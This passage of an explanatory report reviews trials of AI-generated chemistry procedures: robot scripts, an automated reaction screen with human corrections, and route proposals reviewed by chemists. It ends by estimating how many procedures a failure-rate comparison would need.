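The scripts did better on the real robot than in an earlier simulated test. *ABC-Bench* suggests this is because the model could use the robot's simulator in the earlier test but did not always do so thoroughly. In the real trial, the researchers kept running the script and returning the errors to the model until none were left. If that explanation is right, requiring a check works better than leaving it optional.

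A much larger trial tested a chemical idea more than a written procedure. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes work with the company Molecule.one. GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant to a reaction that usually gives little product. Molecule.one's AI system, Maria, turned the plan into detailed instructions, and an automated laboratory ran 10,080 very small reactions.

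The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated 14 of the combinations by hand at a larger scale, and 11 gave more product with the additive than without it. The other three don't necessarily point to a mistake in the instructions, since the additive may not help with those materials.

People also corrected the experimental plans before the laboratory ran them. Their largest correction was to rule out a solvent that they worried could react with some of the other oxidants in the comparison. A check of the plan's format would miss a wrong material like this, and it took a chemist's knowledge to notice it. OpenAI does not report how well the uncorrected plans would have worked.

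The system in *ReTRACE* (2026) proposes routes to a target molecule, which are sequences of reactions that should produce it. For a laboratory trial with two molecules, chemists reviewed the routes for problems such as incompatible chemical groups or reactions in the wrong order, then wrote the procedures themselves. The trial therefore tested only routes that experts had reviewed, and it can't show whether a model would have written correct steps.

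A synthesis route is far from a complete procedure. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) lists what a chemist still has to specify, including the order in which to add the chemicals, the temperatures, the times and the purification method.

None of these trials gives a failure rate that can be compared with the 7.5% at *Organic Syntheses*. To measure one, chemists would have to carry out a varied set of model-written procedures as they stand, after a safety review in which every correction counts as a failure. Even with no failures, they would have to test at least 39 procedures to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 7.5%.
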